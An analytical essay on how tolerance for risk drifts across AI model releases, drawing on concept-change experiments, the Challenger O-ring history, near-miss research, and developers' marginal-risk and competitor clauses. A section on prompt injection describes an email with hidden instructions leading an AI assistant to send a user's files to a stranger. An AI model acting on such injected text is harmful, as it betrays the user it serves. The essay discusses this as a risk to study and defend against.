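A survey like this cannot show which belief came first. People who see nothing wrong with cheating on taxes may assume that many others do it. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers control how common the behaviour appears. But tax evasion and casual sex are very different from helping strangers attack a power grid. People may well be less willing to do what others do when they think a mistake could kill someone.

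### When problems become rare

Standards can also become stricter without anyone intending it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) had participants judge which dots were blue in a series that also included purple ones. When the researchers made blue dots rare, participants began to see purple dots as blue. In a similar experiment, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare.

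The effect extended to ethics. According to Scientific American, the team prepared hundreds of mock research proposals, which independent raters confirmed ranged from ethical through ambiguous to unethical. When unethical proposals became rare, participants began to see innocuous ones as unethical. They had widened their idea of what counted as a problem rather than becoming more tolerant after a run of harmless cases.

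The effect persisted even when Levari and colleagues warned participants about it, and when they instructed and paid participants to resist it. In a Harvard press release that Medical Xpress (2018) republished, Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers, suggested that institutions might need mechanisms to guard against the effect, although nobody yet knew what would work. He added that people whose job is to reduce a problem can't always tell when they have finished.

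Suppose an analyst sorts misuse reports at an AI company. In January, many of the reports describe working attack code. By December, better safeguards have made such cases rare, and she has started logging clumsy scam emails as serious incidents. Her monthly count of serious incidents hardly changes, even though the model has become much safer. If the company uses that count to estimate the risk of its next model, the estimate will be too high.

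In another version of the dot experiment, the researchers made blue dots more common, and participants' concept of blue narrowed instead of expanding. By the same reasoning, an analyst who sees more alarming reports with every new model may stop flagging the milder ones. Levari's result therefore predicts leniency when problems become more common, although it counts against growing leniency when they become rarer.

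It is therefore important to distinguish the frequency of risky releases from the frequency of harm. The "common is moral" experiments concern how often people do something, which here means releasing risky models. Levari's experiments, applied to AI incidents, concern how often people encounter harm. The two frequencies can move in opposite directions, as the table shows.

| Trend | How people judge risky releases, following Lindstrom and colleagues | How people judge borderline harms, following Levari and colleagues |
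|---|---|---|
| Risky releases more common, visible harms rarer | More leniently | More strictly |
| Both more common | More leniently | More leniently |
| Both rarer | More strictly | More strictly |
| Risky releases rarer, visible harms more common | More strictly | More leniently |

In the first row, developers release more dangerous models while their safeguards hold. People might then consider the release of a hacking tool normal but still be outraged when someone uses it for a minor fraud. It is hard to say which reaction would influence the next release more. The last row could occur if developers became more cautious but criminals kept using older open-weight models that nobody could withdraw.

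These predictions are tentative. Participants in Levari's experiments judged many items in quick succession, whereas major AI releases come weeks or months apart and people argue about each one at length. The effect seems more likely among staff who sort incident reports or read test transcripts all day than among executives who make a few release decisions a year. More independent tests would help. According to FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page, a researcher has nominated the study for replication and is looking for collaborators.

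### The safety people want from self-driving cars

Research on self-driving cars is closer to AI releases because it examines what people require of an automated system before they accept it. In three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants in total, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021, *How safe is safe enough?*) found that consumers were reluctant to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high, and potentially unrealistic, safety standards.

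One cause is that most people think they drive better than average, so a car slightly safer than the average driver looks to them like a step down. In Inverse, one of the three researchers cites a survey in which only 2 per cent of high school students rated their leadership abilities as below average. If drivers were equally confident, only 2 per cent would want a car a little safer than the average driver.

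These people set the baseline B in the inequality too low. Suppose the average driver has 10 crashes over some very long distance and a self-driving car would have 9. An average driver who believes she would have only 7 calculates R − B as 9 − 7 = 2, but the correct value is 9 − 10 = −1. If she will accept no added risk (T = 0), she rejects a car that would make her safer.

The other cause is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an automated system even when it performs at least as well as a person. This can make T negative. If the same driver wants the car to have at least two fewer crashes than she would, she will accept no more than 5 crashes, half the true average. Shariff and colleagues found both biases hard to overcome and suggested that advocates of self-driving cars may have been wrong to emphasize safety so much.

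Public tolerance for a new automated system can therefore start very low. If early acceptance loosens people's standards, those standards may have been stricter than the evidence justified, and some leniency would then bring people's judgments closer to the facts. But these studies did not test what happens after acceptance. Someone who gets used to riding in a self-driving car might demand less safety from the next one, or might expect each new car to be safer than the last.

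The car studies also concern a product that people choose for themselves. A model that can write attack code endangers people who never use it and have no say in its release. They cannot compare its risk with that of their own driving, and they might hold it to an even stricter standard.

### Testing the effect with AI releases

None of the experiments above had participants accept one AI release and then judge a riskier one. An experiment that did could use the invented figures from the earlier table of release decisions. Every participant would end by judging the same model. Experts expect nine serious cyberattacks a year from it, two of which would happen even without the model. Before that, researchers would randomly assign participants to one of four groups.

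| Group | What participants do before judging the final model |
|---|---|
| Control | Read about an unrelated product |
| Exposure | Read about a model expected to cause five attacks a year, without judging it |
| Others' acceptance | Read about the same five-attack model and learn that a regulator approved it |
| Own decision | Decide for themselves whether to release the five-attack model |

If the last group accepts the final model more often than the exposure group does, making the earlier decision has an effect beyond that of knowing about a less risky model. The exposure group is needed for this comparison because exposure alone could make people stricter, since nine attacks may look worse beside five than on their own. A difference between the exposure group and the group that learns of the regulator's approval would show how much other people's acceptance affects judgments.

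Some people in the last group will refuse the first model, but the researchers should still include them in the comparison. Without them, the researchers would be comparing unusually tolerant people with an ordinary sample, and earlier acceptance would seem to cause leniency even if it had no effect.

All participants would also say how many attacks they expect (R), how many they think would happen without the model (B), and how many added attacks they would accept (T). If people who accepted the first model expect the same number of attacks as everyone else but would accept more added attacks, their tolerance has risen. If they expect fewer attacks, they have become more optimistic about the model without receiving new evidence about it.

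Another group could make the same decision about the first model and then read that a year had passed without a reported attack. Half would learn that investigators had monitored the model closely, and the other half that nobody had monitored it. People learning from evidence should relax much more if the model was monitored. If both halves relaxed equally, they would be responding to the lack of reported attacks without considering whether anyone had been monitoring the model.

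The study would need far more participants than the penny-jar experiment. It would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50 to 60 per cent. The researchers could look for a ratchet by telling everyone afterwards that criminals had used the final model in a serious attack, then asking about another model with the same expected risk. If earlier accepters still tolerated more risk than the control group after this news, that would indicate a downward ratchet.

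An experiment lasting half an hour can't show how attitudes develop over years of real releases. For that, researchers would need a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly. Each round would have to use the same wording and describe the same hypothetical model, because "the latest AI model" refers to a more capable system every year. A panel could show that the same people had become more tolerant, but it would be much harder to show that earlier releases were the reason, because people who follow AI releases closely differ from those who ignore them, and everyone sees other news in the meantime.

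## How do organisations come to read the absence of disaster as proof of safety?

Before a release, engineers usually test the model, managers read the engineers' summaries, and an executive or a committee gives approval. Companies adopt this process to catch individual errors, but it can also lead them to accept a known danger without anyone choosing to take a bigger risk.

Diane Vaughan developed her account of this process, the normalisation of deviance, in a 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

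### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

NASA's contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the shuttle's booster rockets from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. In a 1977 test, however, pressure opened the joint, although the design analysis had predicted that it would close. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed the same.

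On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches (about 1.3 millimetres) into one of the primary rings. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982, NASA accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA required a backup in such systems, so flying without one needed a waiver, which an official signed in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. He later told the Commission that people in the programme had considered the booster one of their smallest worries.

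After gas damaged two more rings in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with simulated damage 0.095 inches deep had still held pressure. Managers treated the difference, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper, as a safety margin, and NASA required no remedial action in its problem report on the damage. The standard had shifted from keeping gas away from the ring to limiting how far gas burned into it.

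This step is hard to classify as learning or drift. The laboratory result was new evidence about the seal, so an engineer could in good faith have called the step learning. But the result showed only how much damage a ring could survive. The joint still behaved in a way its designers had not intended, and NASA kept flying while Thiokol investigated why.

The damage became more frequent. The Commission's flight-by-flight record shows erosion, escaping gas or traces of heat at the O-rings on two of the first nine flights and twelve of the next fifteen. (The boosters from one of the first nine sank before anyone could inspect them.) On a flight in April 1985, a backup ring was damaged, which meant that the primary ring had failed. The Commission found that NASA then imposed a formal constraint on later launches, but the manager of the booster project regularly waived it.

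The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, Thiokol engineers argued by teleconference against flying in the cold. The joints would be at about 31°F (−1°C), while the coldest on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C). That earlier flight had some of the worst damage, but gas had also escaped past seals at 75°F (24°C), so the data showed no clear link with temperature. The engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

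By then, as Barkett and colleagues describe it, schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but now anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe. Inconclusive evidence was therefore no longer enough to keep the shuttle on the ground.

### Why nobody needed to break a rule

The engineers and managers who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. They had classified the hazard, obtained the waiver and held the reviews. Vaughan rejects the explanation that managers knew the danger and gambled with the astronauts' lives, which researchers call the "amoral calculator" model. She told Astronomy that NASA had followed every prescribed procedure. There was at least one irregularity, since staff processed the 1983 waiver outside the usual control board, although the board's representatives signed it. But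 NASA's acceptance of the damage didn't depend on this irregularity.

Following the rules even made staff more confident. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that they believed they had done everything possible to make the mission safe if they had obeyed every rule. She also shows why the warnings seemed less alarming before the accident than after it. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Others were weak, because they arose in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them again. Eventually the damage became routine, and engineers took its regularity as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

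Vaughan argues that a first decision that succeeds, or merely doesn't obviously fail, sets a precedent for later ones. Newcomers who find the practice strange learn the reasoning behind it and go along. People who have defended a decision in front of colleagues also find it harder to reverse.

Barkett and colleagues list four mechanisms that recur in research on such cases: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. Production pressure at NASA came partly from Congress, because the agency had to keep to its schedule to secure its annual funding. NASA still grounded the shuttle to repair clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but Vaughan found that the schedule did not allow a thorough analysis of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Each safe return then gave false assurance that made the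 next approval easier.

Vaughan also uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can keep people from understanding a problem even when nobody hides it. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings, but senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious the problem was. The four levels of review before each flight therefore tended to confirm the first assessment. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had for years handled small faults with informal workarounds. They did not systematically report these, so people with the authority to act never learned of them.

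Oversight was weak at NASA because its safety office relied on the agency for money and could not run its own tests. For the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. The regulator's managers also overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

These mechanisms also appear outside the three famous accidents. Barkett and colleagues cite a systematic review by Sedlar and colleagues (2023) of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found evidence of the same dynamics in every sector. The review is good evidence that the process is widespread, but it doesn't show how often organisations drift, because it collected studies that apply the idea of normalised deviance, and researchers are more likely to apply that idea where something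 looks wrong.

### What 24 safe flights can prove

NASA had launched the shuttle 24 times without losing one before *Challenger*'s final flight. Suppose that each launch had the same probability of disaster, p, and that the launches were independent. The probability of 24 safe launches in a row is then (1 − p)^24. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record, set the probability at 5 per cent:

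(1 − p)^24 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 12 per cent. A simpler method, dividing 3 by the number of safe trials, gives nearly the same answer. A shuttle with a one-in-50 chance of failing on each launch would have had a 62 per cent chance of an equally clean record. It would take almost 3,000 launches without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one in a thousand.

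Safe launches are some evidence that the next one will be safe, though they don't prove it, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling it "logically invalid" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Someone who initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely should, after 24 safe launches, lower her estimate of the risk on the next one from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent. NASA's error was to be far more confident than its record justified.

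The calculation also assumes that all trials are alike, but no shuttle had flown with joints within 20 degrees Fahrenheit of the temperature on the morning of the *Challenger* disaster. The earlier flights also differed from one another. Technicians checked the seals before launch by forcing air into the joints, and from early 1984 they used two to four times the earlier pressure. This probably made the seals more likely to burn, as engineers came to suspect that the higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty and let hot gas through to the rings.

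AI releases are even less alike, because developers make each model more capable than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and that this chance doubles with every release. The first ten releases then have a 90 per cent chance of all passing without a catastrophe. The eleventh has about a 10 per cent chance of causing one, as much as the previous ten put together, so the developer's clean record is a poor guide to the risk of the next release.

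A single release can count as many trials for harms that could arise in any conversation, because people may use a model millions of times a day. If a million independent conversations pass without a certain kind of error, the upper bound on its rate is about three in a million. But a million requests for recipes reveal very little about what happens when a skilled group tries to use the model to attack a power grid, because the relevant trials are serious attempts and there may have been none.

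### Near misses

A tally of disasters also leaves out near misses. Shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster came back with damaged seals, and although these were near misses, the flights were recorded as successes. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, a NASA paper, warns that a programme with several near misses can look more reliable than a consistently healthy one with a single unusual failure.

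Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people treat near misses as successes. In their first study, NASA staff, students and other participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager who failed. Judging decisions this way rewards luck and gives the lucky manager no reason to change.

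The next studies tested how near misses affect later choices. In the second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option and felt less at risk.

The result is more telling because both groups were given the failure data. Escaping a hazard a few times can teach a lot to someone who knows nothing about it, but should barely change an estimate based on good statistics. For example, if a part has failed in 100 of 1,000 trials, three more trials without a failure should lower the estimated failure rate only from 10 per cent to 9.97 per cent.

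Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they calculate. This complicates the inequality R − B ≤ T, because an official who feels safer after a lucky escape might estimate the same harm (R) as before and approve the release anyway. In the inequality, her tolerance (T) would have risen, though she may not think she has become more tolerant.

Near misses can also make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who had escaped a hazard by luck, such as a hurricane or a storm threatening an oil rig, tended to underestimate it the next time. The effect reversed when they saw the escape as a disaster that had almost happened. The wording of an incident report may therefore matter a good deal. A report that an attacker had reached the customer database when his stolen password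 expired describes a narrow escape, and seems more likely to lead to repairs than one that treats the same event as a success because he obtained no customer data.

These experiments cover a single decision by an individual, whereas NASA's acceptance of the O-rings took years and involved many people. The experiments support Vaughan's claim that competent staff can treat a lucky outcome as a good one, but they don't test the other parts of her account, production pressure and structural secrecy.

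### Is this happening in AI?

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are now present in AI development. The table lists their evidence, with an alternative explanation for each observation.

| Mechanism | Evidence that Barkett and colleagues offer | How it could arise without drift |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Companies and countries compete to be first, and developers have reason to treat safety tests as friction | Some tests may cost time and reveal little |
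| False assurance from success | Developers take good test scores and uneventful releases as proof that both the model and the tests are sound | Good results are some evidence, if the tests and monitoring are good |
| Structural secrecy | Safety researchers have resigned, saying that their companies put products first | Decision-makers may have heard the concerns in full and disagreed |
| Weak oversight | Developers define, run and enforce their own safety tests | Outside oversight of AI was never strong, so it may not have eroded |

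The resignations are probably the most informative of these, because they come from people who saw decisions being made. Barkett and colleagues report that several former employees say that standards gradually loosened as one deployment after another caused no visible harm. But people who leave in protest are not a random sample of staff, and those who think their company handles risk well have less reason to speak publicly.

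Barkett and colleagues admit that the resignations, the revisions to safety policies and the gap between test scores and safety in use are also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. As a partial test, they suggest checking whether policies change in response to safety findings or to competition.

AI developers also often lack the kind of definite expectation NASA had, which was that gas would not reach the O-rings. Anyone could see later that NASA had abandoned that expectation. Barkett and colleagues observe that where no mature standard exists, industry practice becomes the baseline. A developer could then take on more and more risk without departing from any standard, and a historian would find it hard to say when things went wrong.

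### Tolerated prompt injection

Computer security has a clearer standard, that a program should not act on instructions from untrusted sources. AI systems often fail to meet it. If someone asks an AI assistant to summarise her email, and one message contains hidden instructions to send her files to a stranger, the assistant may send them. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in the text they are reading.

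The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in December 2025 that companies had normalised relying on AI models that don't consistently follow instructions, particularly when an attacker is involved. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the main steps of his argument. In his account, companies treat a model's output as reliable and let it trigger actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they relax their guard or drop human review, reasoning that "it worked last time". Eventually they mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security.

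Rehberger had already spent months documenting the weakness. *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), published on his site Embrace The Red, announced more than 20 posts on vulnerabilities in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as writing and running code. The posts covered products including ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. He complained that some vendors seemed unsure how to deal with prompt injection and kept adding risky abilities instead of fixing existing flaws.

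In the O-ring case, NASA's engineers repeatedly found a cause of damage and repaired it, and each repair seemed to work. A vendor can likewise block every published attack while its product remains vulnerable to new ones. People may then find the number of repairs reassuring, although it is a reason to worry.

A period without AI incidents is also harder to interpret than a run of safe flights, because attackers choose when to act. Hot gas can damage a rocket regardless of the rocket's value, but criminals may ignore AI assistants until enough people connect them to bank accounts. The risk could then rise sharply even though the software has not changed.

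Rehberger's demonstrations show that products were vulnerable, but not that companies had become more tolerant of the risk. To show that, he would need to know what companies required earlier, such as how often a person had to approve an agent's actions. A company might also accept some prompt injection after weighing it against the product's usefulness, as banks accept some card fraud. If the company had underestimated the harm, that would be a poor decision, but not necessarily a result of normalisation.

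Willison, a software developer who has long worried about the problem, asked whether anyone would care without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. If he is right to worry, demonstrations by researchers do little to change behaviour, even though companies could act on them before suffering any losses.

### Does knowing about the problem prevent it?

AI developers know about *Challenger*. Many employ large safety teams and publish research on how their own systems could fail. Barkett and colleagues accept that the field is much more self-aware than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage, but argue that awareness is not enough if the organisation still has the structure that produces the problem. They concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

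NASA's later history partly supports the reply. The agency studied the *Challenger* accident in detail and changed its procedures, but still lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 after years of accepting another kind of damage. Vaughan reports that many of its staff saw no parallel, partly because they believed that so many reforms had made NASA a different agency. But NASA had not given its new safety office the direct authority that the Presidential Commission had called for, and local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. The second accident therefore shows that an organisation can study its failures and still have another when its safety offices lack independence, but it is much weaker evidence about an organisation whose safety offices are independent.

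The powers of a developer's safety team are therefore more informative than its size. A team that can run its own tests, report its findings outside the company and stop a release is much better placed than NASA's was. Anthropic's pause in general releases in November 2026 is a sign that safety concerns can still stop a launch at one company. But NASA also stopped launches for dangers it considered clear, so a better test is what a developer does when the evidence is ambiguous.

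Some of the remedies that Barkett and colleagues propose are meant to make ambiguity harder to ignore. Before a release, staff would imagine that it had ended in disaster and work out which decisions could have led there. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing. Developers would treat past deployments as "precedent rather than proof". The wording is unfortunate, because a precedent can commit people to a great deal, but the intention is that every more capable model should need its own evidence of safety.

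They also want to restore the original burden of proof. In a staged release, a developer would expand access only after showing that the next stage was safe, and people not responsible for shipping the product could halt the release. Under that rule *Challenger* would have stayed on the ground, because nobody could show that its seals would hold at 31 degrees. The rule would also hold back safe models whenever the tests were inconclusive, and developers under pressure to release would have a strong incentive to read unclear results as proof of safety.

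## How does a released model become the standard for judging the next?

When tests can't show that a new model is safe, its developer can still make the more modest claim that it adds little to a danger people already face. If a rival sells a model that writes working attack code, a second such model may make few new attacks possible. This argument concerns the baseline, B in the inequality R − B ≤ T, which is the harm that would happen anyway. The developer may estimate risk (R) as carefully as ever and tolerate no more of it (T) than before. The model passes because earlier releases, perhaps including the developer's own, have made the world more dangerous.

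### Choosing a baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several baselines a developer could use. These include what people can do without AI, the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model.

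The choice of baseline can determine whether a model is released. In a hypothetical example, a developer expects people using its new model to carry out nine serious cyberattacks a year, and will accept up to four more than the baseline.

| Baseline (all numbers invented) | R | B | R − B | Outcome if T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world before modern AI | 9 | 2 | 7 | Hold back |
| The best models of 2023 | 9 | 3 | 6 | Hold back |
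| The developer's own last model | 9 | 5 | 4 | Release |
| A competitor's current model | 9 | 8 | 1 | Release |

The model is equally dangerous in every row. A developer that hasn't named its baseline in advance can look at the test results and then choose the comparison that lets it release the model.

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied. Outside advice can also leave the choice open. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend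 comparing increases in risk with "appropriate base cases".

Even a developer that openly adopts a post-AI baseline has to specify whose models the baseline includes. Koessler and colleagues point out that "current AI systems" could include the developer's own models or only its competitors'. If the baseline includes the developer's own models, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

They also ask whether a developer may count models that its competitors are expected to release when judging how much risk its own model adds. Suppose two companies each predict that the other will soon release a model that would lead to nine attacks a year. Each then releases an equally risky model, because it expects those nine attacks to happen anyway. Both predictions come true, although neither company would have released its model if it had expected the other to wait.

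Koessler and colleagues add that developers should state the increase in absolute numbers rather than as a percentage. They observe that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. A percentage limit would also allow larger increases as the danger grew. With a limit of 50 per cent, a developer could add one attack a year to a baseline of two, but 50 to a baseline of 100.

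### Why compare at all?

Safeguards that burden legitimate users are hard to justify if they prevent no harm. A filter might block 1,000 questions a day about software flaws, 10 from criminals and 990 from people trying to repair their systems. If the criminals can get the same answers from a free model, the filter stops no attacks and delays 990 repairs. A developer that judged its model only against the world of 2023 would have to keep the filter anyway.

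In the best-known version of this argument, a 2024 paper on the societal impact of open models, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics of open-weight models should show what dangers these models add beyond those of closed models and older tools such as web search. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that an open model that only copies cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. Under this standard, a critic who shows that a model can describe how to make a poison has not yet shown that it helps a poisoner, who could perhaps find the same recipe in a library.

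Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to measure marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. This works less well for a new danger, such as an AI system escaping human control, because there is little existing harm to subtract.

Comparison is also easier than measuring total risk. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so nobody has good data on how likely a model is to cause one. But it may still be possible to tell whether one model gives attackers more help than another. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. The correct answers needed to score both may be too costly to obtain or may never become known.

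They mention in passing that people often deem long-standing systems "safe by convention". This seriously weakens any comparison with such systems. If nobody ever measured the old system's danger, showing that the new one is about as dangerous does little to establish whether either is safe.

The case for marginal risk also depends on someone comparing the new model with existing tools. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the consultancy Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, find that most current evaluations do not do this systematically. Without such tests, the claim that people could already do what the model enables is only a guess.

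### Ten releases of one unit each

Suppose each new model may add one unit of risk to the riskiest model already available. Let rₙ be the risk of the riskiest model after n releases, measured from the world before modern AI, so that r₀ = 0. The rule is

rₙ ≤ rₙ₋₁ + 1

Suppose the starting risk r₀ is zero and each release may be at most one unit riskier than the one before it. After ten releases, the riskiest model can carry ten units of risk, even though every release met the limit. Under a fixed baseline, the rule is rₙ ≤ r₀ + 1, and the riskiest model cannot exceed one unit.

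The table adds an intermediate case, in which two developers take turns and each compares its new model with its own previous one. The final column is for harms that add up across models.

| Baseline | Riskiest model after ten releases | Sum of the risks of all ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 1 | 10 |
| Developer's own last model | 5 | 30 |
| Riskiest model available | 10 | 55 |

For some kinds of misuse, the riskiest model matters most. A criminal who can use any of the ten models will choose the most helpful one, so the other nine make little difference. But a model that gives bad medical advice harms its own users, and a second such model with different users harms more people. If all ten models stay in use and each has its own users, the total can reach ten units even with a fixed baseline. Someone then has to limit the total as well as each model.

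These figures are maximums, because developers may add less risk than the rule allows and some new models may be safer than the old ones. Risk accumulates only when the baseline moves and each developer may exceed it. A post-AI baseline therefore doesn't add risk if the permitted increase is zero, as under the European transport rule that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones.

A developer could also split a model that would add three units of risk into three upgrades of one unit each, released a few weeks apart. A limit on the increase per year would prevent this, but only if it covered the whole industry. If five developers may each add one unit a year to the risk of the riskiest model available, that maximum can rise by five units a year.

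The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this accumulation "risk creep". It also explains why developers hesitate to set a fixed baseline. A company that held to 2023 standards could fall behind less careful rivals, and might not be able to maintain those standards without industry-wide rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If banks and hospitals repair the flaws attackers used in 2023, a comparison with that year is no longer a good guide to what a model can do to them.

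A developer could combine the two approaches by requiring each model to stay within both a limit on the increase in risk and a fixed cap on the total. With a cap of four units, the highest permitted risk could rise by one unit per release for four releases, and then no further. Tse and colleagues make a similar proposal, setting fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release.

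A cap on aggregate risk is hard to respect once the risk has exceeded it. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. But if the riskiest model is open-weight, no developer can bring the total back down through its own restraint.

### Clauses about competitors

Some developers' safety policies consider competitors' models when judging risk. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025, and that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The six belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

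Companies judge new models against different baselines. Amazon asks whether a model gives a material advantage over "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include rival models. Microsoft compares its models with available open-weight models, among other tools. Meta applies its most serious rating only if a disaster would not happen without that particular model. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a line from its framework about how its adoption of the protocols depended on what others did, but it may still relax security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker protection.

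OpenAI and Anthropic wrote explicit conditions for lowering their safeguards. OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025. It applies when another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements if it meets these conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that the situation has occurred.
2. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
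3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. Its conditions are fairly demanding as written, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI was also rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, so the clause may have since been changed or removed.

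Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

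The policy changed again in 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep certain protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless, but it does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

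Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) already contained the competitor clause, so Anthropic is not quite accurate in describing its earlier policy as a commitment to reduce its own risks to acceptable levels whatever others did. But under that policy, marginal risk was a reason for an exception after a specific event. Anthropic can now use it as part of its case for going ahead whenever the industry as a whole poses a high risk.

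Anthropic must also publish a report that compares its models' abilities and safeguards with those of its competitors, explains how the comparison affected its decision, and describes what it did to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and one other officer can approve it themselves. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. For at least one danger, the development of new chemical and biological weapons, it gives the example of comparing the risk with that in a world that had only the best models of 2023.

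It is unclear whether any developer has formally relied on such a clause. Anthropic wrote in the July policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Anthropic paused general releases in November 2026 while OpenAI was giving selected customers a model rated Critical, so a company permitted to follow a rival does not always do so. OpenAI's clause would require a public announcement, but a comparison inside a capability threshold, such as Meta's, is harder to observe because a company can conclude that its model adds nothing new without announcing any change.

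### Would the total risk really stay the same?

Both clauses assume that a company can lower its safeguards without making the world much more dangerous. According to Williams and colleagues, to know this the company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

It is difficult for a company to compare its own model's risks with those of a rival's. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections because it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company unsure about its own model will find it even harder to judge a rival's. Rivals may exaggerate their models' abilities in public and keep some of their safeguards secret. Williams and colleagues also suspect that companies overrate their own protections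 and underrate those of competitors. All of these make it easier for a company to conclude that the rival's model is more dangerous.

For misuse, they identify three conditions that would have to hold, even if the two models were equally capable:

- **Awareness.** Criminals must know that the rival's model can help them. Many will simply try the best-known product.
- **Easy switching.** They must be able to use the rival's model without much trouble. An open-weight model may require expensive computers or technical skill.
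- **No gain from combining models.** Access to both models must be no more useful than access to one. This may fail if one is better at planning an attack and the other at writing code.

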